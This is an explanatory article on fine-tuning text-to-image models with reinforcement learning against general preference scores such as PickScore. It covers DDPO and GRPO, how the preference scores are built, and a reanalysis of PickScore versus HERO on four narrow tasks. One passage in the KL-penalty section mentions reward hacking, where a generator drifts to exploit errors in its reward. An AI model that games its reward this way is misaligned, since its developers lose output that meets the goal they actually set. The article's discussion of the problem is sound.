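# General human-preference scores as rewards for fine-tuning text-to-image models on narrow tasks

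## How an image generator is trained with a reward

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images. The resulting base model can draw a plausible version of most things people ask for, but it still gets details wrong, such as drawing the wrong number of objects or putting the right colour on the wrong one. Fine-tuning is further training, on a much smaller scale, that shifts what the model tends to produce. In fine-tuning with a reward, a program or a person gives each generated image a numerical score, and the training makes the model produce high-scoring images more often.

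Many developers use an existing general preference score for that number. The score comes from a separate model, trained on many people's choices between images to predict which image people would prefer for a given prompt. It works on any prompt, and its builders have already paid for the labelling. But someone who fine-tunes an image generator often wants something narrower than a picture people like, such as exactly one blue rose in a vase, and it isn't obvious that rewarding general appeal will teach the generator to produce that. Whether it does depends partly on how the training uses scores to change the generator.

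### From noise to image

The early experiments with rewards used diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to real images in stages until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. Generation starts from pure noise, $x_T$, and removes it in $T$ small steps. At each step the network receives the current noisy image $x_t$, the prompt $c$ and the step number $t$, and estimates a slightly cleaner image. Adding a little fresh noise to that estimate gives $x_{t-1}$. The finished image is $x_0$.

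Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, write a single step as

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the network, $\mu_\theta$ is its estimate, and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of fresh noise, which the sampler fixes in advance for each step. The formula describes a bell curve centred on the network's estimate. Two runs with the same prompt therefore end in different images, because both the starting noise and the noise at each step differ. (Stable Diffusion, the open model in many of these experiments, does all this on a compressed version of the image and decodes it at the end. Nothing below depends on that.)

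Flow-matching models, now the usual choice for newer generators, learn the direction of a straight path between image and noise. The sampler follows that path from noise back to an image without adding any noise. Reinforcement learning needs random variation to learn from, so *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise at each step in a way that leaves the overall distribution of images at every noise level unchanged.

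### Denoising as a series of actions

Training aims to raise the average reward, $J(\theta)$, over the images the model generates. Directly raising the probability of good images would require computing how probable the model makes each finished image, which nobody can do exactly because an enormous number of noise paths could lead to the same image. The probability of a single denoising step is easy to calculate, though, because the step's outcome follows a bell curve.

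So Black and colleagues treat the run as a sequence of decisions, like the moves in a game whose result arrives only at the end. The situation before each move consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. Every step earns zero except the last, which earns the reward $r(x_0, c)$ of the finished image. They named the resulting method Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization, or DDPO, and its basic update is

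$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_0, c)\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\right]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the direction of parameter change that increases the quantity after it fastest. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over denoising runs by the current model, and the sum covers the steps of one run. The term $\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)$ is the logarithm of the probability of the step the sampler took. In practice, the training algorithm generates a batch of images, gets a reward for each, computes for every step the parameter change that would make that step more likely, and multiplies that change by the image's reward.

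Each step draws $x_{t-1}$ from a bell curve centred on the network's estimate $\mu_\theta$, so $\log p_\theta$ equals $-\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2$ plus a constant. Making a step more likely therefore means moving $\mu_\theta$ towards the $x_{t-1}$ that the noise produced. The noise varies the steps at random, and training shifts the network's output towards the variations that led to high rewards.

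An older alternative, reward-weighted regression, keeps the ordinary diffusion training but gives more weight to generated images with high rewards. It ignores the individual denoising steps and only approximates the objective. Black and colleagues compared it with DDPO on image file size and predicted aesthetic quality, and DDPO reached higher rewards on every task.

Early steps settle the composition and late ones the fine texture, but the DDPO formula multiplies every step by the same final reward. If a run goes wrong early and then recovers, the formula rewards the mistake too. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, instead estimate the finished image at each step, score that estimate, and credit the step with the change in score. They report faster training, but their method still raises the same reward, so it doesn't help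 when that reward measures the wrong thing.

DDPO needs only a number for each image as the reward, however that number is produced. Black and colleagues used the image's JPEG file size, which users can't ask for in a prompt because captions hardly ever mention it. When the model was rewarded for small files, it removed the backgrounds and smoothed what was left. It moved from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings when the reward came from an aesthetic predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings.

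When the reward is a neural network, another option is to send gradients back through the reward model into the generator. This directly gives the parameter change that raises the score. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that this needs a differentiable reward, so a person's verdict can't be used. *DanceGRPO* (2025) adds that the method uses a lot of memory for video.

### Reusing images without moving too far

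Generating images is the slow part, so it pays to make several updates from one batch. After the first update, however, the images come from a slightly outdated model with parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$. The correction is a probability ratio,

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)}$$

which is 1 when the new model gives a step the same probability as the old one, and 1.1 when the new model makes it ten per cent more likely. Multiplying each step's contribution by $\rho_t$ corrects for the outdated batch, but the correction becomes unreliable once the two models differ much. DDPO therefore borrows a limit from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each step, training raises

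$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $A$, the advantage, is the reward after adjustment for what was to be expected, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of it. Suppose $A$ is positive. Raising $\rho_t$ increases the expression until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$, and after that the expression is flat and the step gives no further push. With a negative $A$ the same thing happens at $1-\varepsilon$.

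Black and colleagues generated 256 images per round, made four updates from them, and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, which is very small for reinforcement learning. With this setting, a well-rewarded step stops affecting the updates once its probability has risen by 0.01%.

### Comparing images for the same prompt

PPO normally trains a second network to predict the reward to expect from a prompt. Black and colleagues instead kept a running average and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. Most work since 2025 uses an even simpler method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), first developed for language models. *Flow-GRPO* and *DanceGRPO* adapted it to image generation, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth in its use since mid-2025, including for video, speech and 3D.

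GRPO generates a group of $G$ images for one prompt and compares each with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of image $i$, and "std" is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they spread. Liu and colleagues used groups of 24, but this example uses four images for the prompt "photo of one blue rose in a vase", with invented rewards of 21.0, 21.5, 22.0 and 23.5. Their mean is 22.0. The squared distances from the mean are 1, 0.25, 0 and 2.25, which average 0.875. The standard deviation is the square root of that average, about 0.94.

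| Image | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.0 | −1.0 | −1.07 |
| B | 21.5 | −0.5 | −0.53 |
| C | 22.0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 23.5 | +1.5 | +1.60 |

Training makes the steps that produced image D more likely and those that produced A and B less likely. Image C has no effect of its own, although its reward is higher than A's and B's.

Adding 100 to all four rewards wouldn't change the advantages. Only reward differences between images for the same prompt affect the training, so it makes no difference whether blue roses in general score above or below sunsets. This also holds on average for the basic DDPO update, because subtracting any number that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged. For a general preference score to teach the model to draw one blue rose in a vase, it has to give such images higher scores than the other images the model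 generates for that prompt. A trait that all the images in the group share, good or bad, can't contribute to the training.

Dividing by the standard deviation also has a drawback. If the differences in the table were a hundred times smaller, with rewards running from 21.00 to 21.025, the advantages would again be the same. A group of images with nearly equal rewards therefore changes the model about as much as a group with large differences, even if the small differences are mostly error in the score.

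If all the images in a group get the same reward, the model has nothing to learn from. This can happen on hard prompts when the reward only registers success, because every image in a group with no successes gets zero. Black and colleagues had a similar problem with "a dolphin riding a bike", a prompt on which the base model never succeeded. They thought that training on this prompt alone would probably never have helped, because there would have been no reward signal, and that the model improved on it only because it was also learning from easier prompts. Hiranaka and colleagues assume that the base model already produces a suitable image some of the time, and aim to make such images more frequent.

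### Staying close to the base model

Clipping limits the change in one round, measured from the model that generated the batch. Over many rounds small changes add up, and the model can end up far from where it began, sometimes by exploiting errors in the reward (reward hacking). The usual brake is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training subtracts from its objective the quantity $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For two bell curves with the same spread the divergence is simple:

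$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

with $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ the estimate that the unchanged base model gives for the same noisy image. In effect, the fine-tuned network pays for every departure from what the base model would have done, and the price grows with the square of the distance.

How much the KL penalty helps was disputed for a while. Black and colleagues didn't use one. They looked at the images and picked the last saved version of the model before quality declined, citing earlier work which suggested that a KL penalty may do no more than stopping early. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty preserved image quality. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to do well on GenEval, an automatic test of whether images contain the requested objects, counts, colours and positions. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% with or without the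 penalty, but an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. Training with the penalty took longer.

When the reward was PickScore, a widely used general preference score, training without the penalty instead made the pictures far less varied. Different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures in a single style. Measured quality held up, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overlap between PickScore and the measures they used to check it. Adding the penalty prevented the loss of variety and lowered the reward only slightly, from 23.41 to 23.31.

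The KL penalty depends only on how far the model has moved, though, so it is the same for a model that has moved towards single blue roses as for one that has moved equally far towards dramatic lighting. The penalty can slow down training on the wrong reward, but it can't correct the reward.

### Two kinds of goal

The training described so far works the same way whatever the reward measures. Liu and colleagues used the same algorithm with PickScore and with rule-based checks of object counts, though the two rewards serve different kinds of goals. PickScore predicts which images people will prefer, while the checks test whether an image contains the number of objects the prompt asked for.

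One kind of goal is to produce pictures that people like. PickScore, a model trained on users' choices between pairs of images, estimates this. Its scores are comparative, so a score of 22 places an image above one that scores 21, but no score marks the point at which an image counts as "liked". The score also combines everything that leads people to choose one picture over another, from fidelity to the prompt to pleasant light.

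The other kind is that the picture meets a written condition. For "photo of one blue rose in a vase", Hiranaka and colleagues told their evaluators to check that the subject is a rose, that it is blue, that there is only one, and that it is inside a vase. An image passes if it meets all four points, regardless of how attractive it is. Such a rule is a success condition, and the success rate is the share of generated images that meet it.

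The four images in the table could instead receive a reward of 1 for meeting the condition and 0 otherwise. If only B, which had a preference score of 21.5, shows one blue rose in a vase, and D is the splendid bouquet, then B has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. With the preference score as the reward, B's advantage was −0.53, so training would have made the only correct image less likely.

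## How a general preference score is made

The rose example used invented preference scores. The choices behind PickScore's real ones came from a public web app.

### Choices in a web app

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) wanted preferences from people making images for their own purposes. They publicised an app on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and users signed in with a Gmail or Discord account. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and clicked the one they preferred, or marked a tie if neither stood out. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and the user chose again, until they changed the prompt. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, versions of Stable Diffusion XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5.

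The team had also piloted the app with two images and no tie option, and with four images and no tie option. Showing two images with a tie option kept users most engaged and led to the most agreement between raters.

To keep out bad data, the team banned users who generated sexual or otherwise unsafe images, ran several copies of the app at once, or judged implausibly fast. They blocked a list of phrases and capped each user at 1,000 interactions, a limit they occasionally raised. Before training, they removed the banned users' data and any remaining prompts that contained blocked phrases. They acknowledge that some unsafe images and careless judgements probably got through.

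The app had gathered 968,965 judgements on 66,798 prompts from 6,394 users when the paper came out. PickScore used an earlier, filtered copy with 583,747 training pairs, covering 37,523 prompts from 4,375 users. The team set aside another 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, and took one pair from each: 500 for choosing the best version of the model and 500 for the final test. (The dataset kept growing, and a later release has more than a million examples, which is why other papers quote other sizes.)

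### From a prompt and an image to a number

PickScore starts from CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images on the internet which caption belongs to which picture. CLIP has two networks. One turns a text into a list of numbers, the other turns an image into a list of the same length, and the lists are similar when text and image match. PickScore keeps this design:

$$s(c, x) = k\; E_{\text{txt}}(c)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(x)$$

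Here $c$ is the prompt, $x$ is the image, and $E_{\text{txt}}$ and $E_{\text{img}}$ are the two networks. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and $k$ is a scale factor that CLIP learns. Before fine-tuning, the score measures how well the image fits the text. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to give higher scores to images that users chose.

To do that, they turned the scores of a pair into a predicted probability that the user prefers image 1:

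$$\hat{p}_1 = \frac{e^{s(c,x_1)}}{e^{s(c,x_1)} + e^{s(c,x_2)}}$$

The prediction for image 2 is $\hat{p}_2 = 1 - \hat{p}_1$. The user's actual verdict becomes a pair of numbers $(p_1, p_2)$, which is (1, 0) for image 1, (0, 1) for image 2 and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Training then lowers the loss

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{2} p_i\,(\log p_i - \log \hat{p}_i)$$

This is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, now between the verdict and the prediction.

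Take images B and D from the rose example. B shows one blue rose in a vase and has a score of 21.5, and D, the bouquet, has 23.5. With $k = 100$, these scores would come from products of 0.215 and 0.235 (also invented). The gap is 2, and $e^2$ is about 7.39, so the predicted probability that a user prefers the bouquet is $7.39/8.39$, or 0.88. What happens next depends on the user's verdict:

| User's verdict | Loss | Push on the gap between D and B |
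|---|---|---|
| Prefers D | 0.13 | +0.12 |
| Tie | 0.43 | −0.38 |
| Prefers B | 2.13 | −0.88 |

The push is the verdict for D (1, 0.5 or 0) minus the predicted 0.88. A vote for the bouquet therefore widens the gap slightly (a push of 0.12), while a vote for the single rose narrows it a lot (a push of −0.88). If many users judged this pair, the pushes would cancel out once the predicted probability matched the share who chose D, with ties counting as half. A more lopsided vote therefore leads to a larger gap.

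In Pick-a-Pic, 4.7% of the distinct prompts appear more than 50 times each, and together they account for 34.9% of the examples (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023, *Human Preference Score v2*). Kirstain and colleagues gave each pair less weight the more often its prompt occurred. Training took less than an hour on eight A100 graphics processors.

On the 500 test pairs, PickScore's accuracy was 70.5% and human raters' was 68.0%. A prediction earned one point for matching the user's verdict and half a point if exactly one of the two was a tie. CLIP without the fine-tuning scored 60.8%, and random guessing scored 56.8%. These results suggest that PickScore predicts a user's choice about as well as another person would. The paper calls PickScore's result superhuman, but the lead of 2.5 points is only about a dozen pairs, and with a sample this small each figure could easily be off by two points. The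 human raters were also friends and colleagues of the team who had to guess what a stranger had in mind.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The formula for $\hat{p}_1$ is much older than image generators. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Their model gives each item a single strength and assumes that the gap between two strengths fixes how often one item beats the other. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, show that the losses behind several preference scores, including PickScore, look different on paper but all reduce to the Bradley–Terry form (leaving ties aside):

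$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_h - s_l)}\right)$$

where $s_h$ is the score of the preferred image and $s_l$ that of the rejected one.

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. Gaps add up, so if A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, A is 2 above C, and the model predicts that 88% of people would choose A over C even if nobody compared them. This is useful for data like Pick-a-Pic, where thousands of users each judged their own images. The model can put all those separate choices on a common scale, but only by assuming that a single scale fits everyone's choices.

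### What a single score loses

Suppose 60 out of 100 people always want the lush bouquet and the other 40 always want the single rose. Or suppose all 100 hardly care, and each picks the bouquet six times out of ten. Bradley–Terry gives the same score gap in both cases, $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. In the first case, the score is always wrong about 40 people. We couldn't tell from Pick-a-Pic's data which case applies, because each recorded choice comes from one user.

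Training with GRPO can make this worse because it rescales the rewards within each group. If a group contained only these two images, a 60–40 split would push the generator towards bouquets as strongly as a near-unanimous vote. In larger groups, the gap between their rewards matters only relative to the other reward differences in the group.

Wu and colleagues see averaging annotators' rankings as a strength. On the test set for their score, HPSv2, two annotators agreed with each other on 78.1% of comparisons, while a single annotator agreed with the averaged ranking on 85.0%. The average is therefore a good way to predict the preferences of someone you know nothing about, but it is a poor training target when a user has already said they want something most people don't.

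The labels also don't record why users chose an image. A user who clicked on the bouquet might have liked the colours, disliked a crooked stem in the other picture, or not cared how many roses there were. The label is the same in each case, so the model has to infer what mattered from patterns across half a million pairs. If attractive images usually also fit their prompts, those patterns provide little information for separating the two qualities. When Kirstain and colleagues looked at cases where PickScore and unmodified CLIP disagreed, they noticed that PickScore often favoured the prettier image, sometimes at the expense of the prompt. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) say more generally, in *Arena-T2I Hard*, that scores of this type conflate aesthetics with prompt-following. *HPSv3++* (2026), a successor to HPSv3, addresses this problem by having annotators judge separately how well each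 image followed the text and how good it looked.

Even if the reasons for people's choices were known, a single score wouldn't show how much each one counted. Suppose a correct count adds 1 point to an image's score and rich lighting adds 1.5. A beautifully lit picture with the wrong number of roses then scores half a point higher than a plain one with the right number, and the preference model predicts that 62% of people would choose it. That prediction may well be accurate, but when success requires the correct count, better lighting can't make up for a wrong one.

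The prompt is one of the score's inputs, so in principle the score could give counting more weight when the prompt stresses a number. To learn this, it would need enough training examples with such prompts, in which users favored images with the right number of objects. The few sample prompts printed in the Pick-a-Pic paper mostly name a subject and perhaps a style, such as "A panda bear as a mad scientist".

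### Paid raters and written rules

Three other widely used scores relied mainly on paid raters, and their developers had to decide what raters should do when looks and accuracy conflict. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) hired annotators through a professional labelling company. The table includes PickScore for comparison.

| Score | Base network | Judgements | Who judged | What they were asked | Prompts |
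|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP-H | 583,747 training pairs | 4,375 app users | Pick the preferred image or mark a tie | The users' own |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 pairs | Trained annotators from a labelling company | Rate prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank 4 to 9 images | 8,878 user-written prompts from the public database DiffusionDB |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 798,090 pairs, derived from rankings | 57 contractors, including 7 quality checkers | Rank images by prompt match and image quality | DiffusionDB prompts rewritten by ChatGPT, plus photo captions from the COCO dataset |
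| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million pairs in its dataset, about 1.52 million in training | 9 to 19 screened annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | Pick the preferred image, weighing detail, artistry, aesthetics and text together | HPSv2's prompts, descriptions of photographs, and user prompts from JourneyDB and Midjourney |

BLIP, like CLIP, is a model that connects images and text. Qwen2-VL-7B is a language model that also accepts images, and HPSv3 adds a small network on top that outputs the score. (Ban and colleagues name the later Qwen2.5-VL-7B as its base, but Ma and colleagues, who built it, give Qwen2-VL-7B.)

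The judgement counts aren't directly comparable. For HPSv2's training data, one person ranked each group of four images. Each ranking yields six pairs, so the 645,090 training pairs come from 107,515 rankings. The remaining pairs are test data, for which ten people ranked each group. HPSv3's larger training total includes 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward's dataset and 250,000 from HPSv2's. HPSv3 therefore isn't a fully independent check on a generator trained with PickScore, because it was trained partly on the same human choices as PickScore.

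The written rules for annotators matter a great deal for narrow tasks. Under the guide for HPSv2's annotators, a clearly more attractive and faithful-looking image takes precedence even if the other one fits the prompt better. Prompt match should decide mainly when the images look about equally good. In one of the guide's examples, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", the first image shows a cat with elf ears where the horns should be. The second is blurry, with repeated parts and a badly broken structure. The cat with elf ears ranks first.

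ImageReward's rules are similar. They usually rank fidelity (whether things have their proper shape) and harmlessness above prompt match, unless one image clearly fits the prompt better and is only slightly worse in other respects. HPSv3's instructions warn annotators not to judge images only by how well they match the text.

These rules make sense for finding out which picture people would rather have. But if the task is a cat with two horns, an annotator who correctly follows HPSv2's guide trains the score to rank a failed image first. The rules therefore create some of the reward-target mismatch, the difference between what the reward ranks higher and what the success condition accepts, before any training error.

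### Filtering out disagreement

Ma and colleagues put more effort than the others into getting consistent answers. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs. Anyone who wanted to annotate then had to match the reference answer on at least 16 out of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in the main collection, and only pairs with high agreement went into training. The paper gives the threshold as 0.95 in some places and 0.9 in others, and the measure is a confidence figure rather than a simple share of votes, since one of its examples combines eight matching votes out of nine with a confidence of 0.98. (The Midjourney pairs skipped this procedure and use the choices of the people who made the images.)

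The filter removes careless mistakes, but it also removes pairs on which careful people disagree. The score is therefore trained on the easy cases and has to extrapolate to contested ones.

HPSv3 allows for some uncertainty in the labels. Its network estimates the centre and spread of a bell curve for each image's score, then averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the curves of the two images being compared. A wide spread pulls the prediction towards 50%, which reduces the penalty for a doubtful label. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic's test pairs and from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPSv3's own. The spread doesn't show who disagreed or about what. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that one overall score gives no insight into particular qualities such as colour fidelity or sharpness, and that their prompts may neglect specialised fields such as medicine.

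Each preference score does best with the kind of raters, prompts and instructions it learned from. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, HPSv2 was right on 83.3% of its own test pairs but only 63.8% of Pick-a-Pic's, and PickScore was right on 70.5% of its own but only 61.6% of ImageReward's.

High accuracy can also come from easy test pairs. HPSv2's test set compares images from nine generators of very different quality. Annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0. In GRPO, all the images in a group come from the same generator, so the reward is mostly used to compare images of similar quality, on which even people often disagree. For this reason, *HPSv3++* uses pairs of images that one generator made for the same prompt.

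### From measuring to training

Most of these scores were first developed for evaluation. Kirstain and colleagues recommended PickScore for comparing image generators. Across nine combinations of generator and settings, its rankings had a correlation of 0.917 with those of human raters. The usual measure, FID, which compares generated images with real photographs and ignores the prompt, had a correlation of −0.900. They also recommended PickScore for choosing among outputs. When they generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, raters preferred it to an ordinary single image in 71.4% of comparisons. They mentioned reinforcement learning only as a possible later use. Wu and colleagues likewise presented HPSv2 as a benchmark.

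Xu and colleagues proposed ImageReward for both purposes from the start. They argued that generating many images and discarding most of them is too inefficient in practice, and that it would be better to train the generator to produce good ones. Their method, ReFL, sends gradients from the ImageReward score back into the generator at a randomly chosen late denoising step. On prompts from real users, raters preferred the resulting model to the base model in about 59% of comparisons. In 2025, Ma and colleagues introduced HPSv3 and, in the same paper, tested it as a reward alongside PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.

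A score that ranks images can also be used for training with little extra code, because both uses need only a number for each image. But the score is harder to rely on in training, because the generator keeps changing in response to it and may start to produce images unlike any that the raters judged. By contrast, ranking 100 finished pictures only selects among images the base model already produces.

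Developers who download a finished preference score can skip the annotation work, which took Xu and colleagues two months for their dataset. The score is also faster than human judgment. Annotators took an average of 5.7 and 9.6 seconds on the two example pairs whose timings Ma and colleagues report. At that pace, one person would need 12 to 20 minutes to compare the 256 images from a single round of DDPO as 128 pairs, and 60 to 100 hours for 300 rounds. A scoring model can judge the images without holding up training. A developer can also use the same score for different tasks, such as generating one blue rose in a vase this week and a horned cat the next.

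## PickScore as the reward on four narrow tasks

Hiranaka and colleagues used PickScore as a ready-made reward for four tasks, including the blue rose. Their paper, from the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, is mostly about HERO, a method they developed at Sony AI and three universities. In HERO, a person judges images during training. A short appendix tests whether PickScore could have replaced that person's judgments.

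### The prompts and success conditions

| Task | Prompt | What an image must show to count as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Blue rose | "photo of one blue rose in a vase" | A rose, blue, only one, inside a vase |
| Black cat | "a black cat sitting inside a cardboard box" | One black cat sitting in the box, in a pose a cat could hold, with no part of it passing through the cardboard. The box must have a shape that would work as a box |
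| Narcissus | "narcissus by a quiet spring and its reflection in the water" | The flower, not the figure from Greek myth. The reflection contains everything in the scene that it should and nothing else, and it matches |
| Mountain | "beautiful mountains viewed from a train window" | Mountains seen from a train window, without the body of the viewer's own train in the picture. Any other trains aren't about to collide, and any rails are usable (no right-angle turns) |

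These conditions are stricter than the prompts. The mountain prompt doesn't rule out a view of the train itself, so an image can match the prompt well and still fail. PickScore takes only the prompt and the image as input, so it isn't given the extra conditions.

The base model was Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the PickScore runs, Hiranaka and colleagues used DDPO with the same training settings as HERO, but they trained for 50 epochs instead of 8. An epoch here is one round of generating images, scoring them and updating the model. HERO's rounds had 64 images, so if the PickScore runs had rounds of the same size, PickScore scored 3,200 images per task, while HERO's evaluators judged 512. Hiranaka and colleagues then calculated each success rate from 200 new images. (They left out the paper's fifth task, drawing a normal human hand.)

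| Task | Base model | PickScore training | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue rose | 0.354 | 0.710 | 0.807 |
| Black cat | 0.422 | 0.555 | 0.750 |
| Narcissus | 0.406 | 0.615 | 0.912 |
| Mountain | 0.412 | 0.375 | 0.995 |

PickScore training raised the success rate on three of the four tasks. It doubled the rate for the blue rose and added 21 percentage points for the narcissus and 13 for the cat. The rate fell on the mountain task.

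A developer with only PickScore would have been better off using it for three of these four tasks. However, the PickScore models still failed on 29% to 63% of their images and did worse than HERO on every task. Hiranaka and colleagues conclude that large datasets of general preferences may not suit specific tasks like these.

On the blue rose task, training on PickScore made correct images much more common, unlike in the invented bouquet example, where the preference score made the only correct image less likely. One plausible reason is that many of the base model's mistakes were obvious, such as leaving out the vase, which it often did. Even unmodified CLIP can detect to some extent that an image with the vase fits the prompt better. But the published success rates don't separate colour, count and vase, so the improvement could have come mostly from vases and blue petals, with little progress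 on drawing exactly one rose.

### Did PickScore make the mountain task worse?

For the mountain task, Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that the goal conflicts with general taste, because people usually prefer a landscape without a window in the way. They didn't test this possible explanation.

Before looking for an explanation, it's worth checking how solid the fall is. The base model's figure comes from the paper's main experiment, which used three sets of 64 images, or 192 in total. A rate of 0.412 means that 79 of them passed. For the PickScore model, 75 of 200 passed. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary if someone generated fresh images from the same two models, is

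$$\sqrt{\frac{0.412 \times 0.588}{192} + \frac{0.375 \times 0.625}{200}} = \sqrt{0.00126 + 0.00117} \approx 0.049$$

The fall is 0.412 − 0.375 = 0.037, about three quarters of one standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 45% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true change runs from a loss of 0.13 to a gain of 0.06.

Even that range is too narrow, because it covers only chance variation in which images the models generated. Training the same model again with different random numbers can also change the result. Hiranaka and colleagues report one figure per task for PickScore and don't report the spread between runs. They do report it for HERO, where the standard deviation across three runs on the blue rose task was 0.115. If the three resulting models had been equally good and the judges equally strict, the standard deviation between sets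 of 64 images would have been only about 0.05.

The gains on the other three tasks are clearer under the same calculation, at 2.7 standard errors for the cat, 4.2 for the narcissus and 7.6 for the blue rose. Even the top of the mountain task's range, a gain of 6 points, is well below the gains on the other tasks. The evidence supports the claim that PickScore training failed to help with the mountain view, but not that it did harm.

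The task wasn't too hard for the base model, either. After HERO's training, 191 of 192 images passed.

It's also unclear why the PickScore model's images failed. Some of the 125 failures may be attractive landscapes with no window frame, but a picture of the viewer's own train curving through a valley would also fail, and so would one with rails that turn at a right angle. Hiranaka and colleagues mention both missing window frames and impossible views when they describe this task's images from methods that use little or no training. A preference for open landscapes could explain the missing frames, but not the bent rails.

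### What else differed between PickScore and HERO

HERO led by 0.097 on the blue rose task, but its scores had a standard deviation of 0.115 between runs. With three runs, the standard error of its average is about 0.066, so the lead is only about one and a half standard errors, even before allowing for uncertainty in PickScore's figure. On the narcissus and mountain tasks, HERO led by 0.297 and 0.620, with a standard deviation of only 0.007 on each, so those leads are too large to attribute to chance.

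HERO's lead may not come entirely from the reward, however. Some starting noise leads to better compositions than others, and HERO saves the noise behind images that the evaluator approved. In later rounds, half of the images start from noise close to that of the single best image, and the rest start from noise close to that of any image the evaluator marked as good. The images in HERO's final test started this way too. Hiranaka and colleagues don't say whether the PickScore runs did anything similar. If the PickScore images started from ordinary random noise, part of HERO's lead comes from choosing good starting points, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing PickScore with a person. Testing the HERO-trained model from ordinary noise would show how much the starting points matter.

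Another of HERO's settings may have limited the PickScore runs. To save time, HERO calculates its updates from only the last few denoising steps (six out of 50, by the paper's formula). But the early steps determine the composition, including whether there's a window frame at all. The network uses the same parameters at every step, so training on the late steps changes the early ones too, but only indirectly. HERO can also influence composition through the saved noise. If the PickScore runs used the short update without the saved noise, they were a weak test of what PickScore can do, though not a useless one, since they still produced a large gain on the blue rose.

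The judging may also have favored HERO. Each of the three people in the main experiment gave the feedback for one HERO run and then judged the results of every method for that run. People can reasonably disagree about whether a cardboard box looks functional or a reflection looks consistent, so each HERO model had a chance to learn its own judge's reading of the rules, which PickScore training did not offer. Hiranaka and colleagues don't mention hiding from the judges which method had produced an image, and they don't say who judged the PickScore images. Any resulting bias probably matters little for a lead of 62 points but could matter a lot for a lead of 10.

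### A longer prompt or four good pictures

The paper's main experiment includes two methods that take much less effort. In one, Hiranaka and colleagues asked GPT-4 to improve each prompt and gave the result to the base model, with no training. The other was DreamBooth, which fine-tunes an image generator on a handful of example pictures. The examples here were the four images the evaluator picked as the best from the base model's first batch.

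| Task | Base model | Longer prompt | DreamBooth | PickScore training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue rose | 0.354 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.710 |
| Black cat | 0.422 | 0.365 | 0.453 | 0.555 |
| Narcissus | 0.406 | 0.276 | 0.854 | 0.615 |
| Mountain | 0.412 | 0.938 | 0.922 | 0.375 |

On the mountain task, the longer prompt more than doubled the success rate. The original prompt mentioned the window in a single word at the end of a sentence about beautiful mountains, while GPT-4's version describes the window frame, the glass and reflections of the train's interior. The base model could evidently draw the right view almost every time once the prompt described it in detail, so rewording the prompt is worth trying before training a model for this task.

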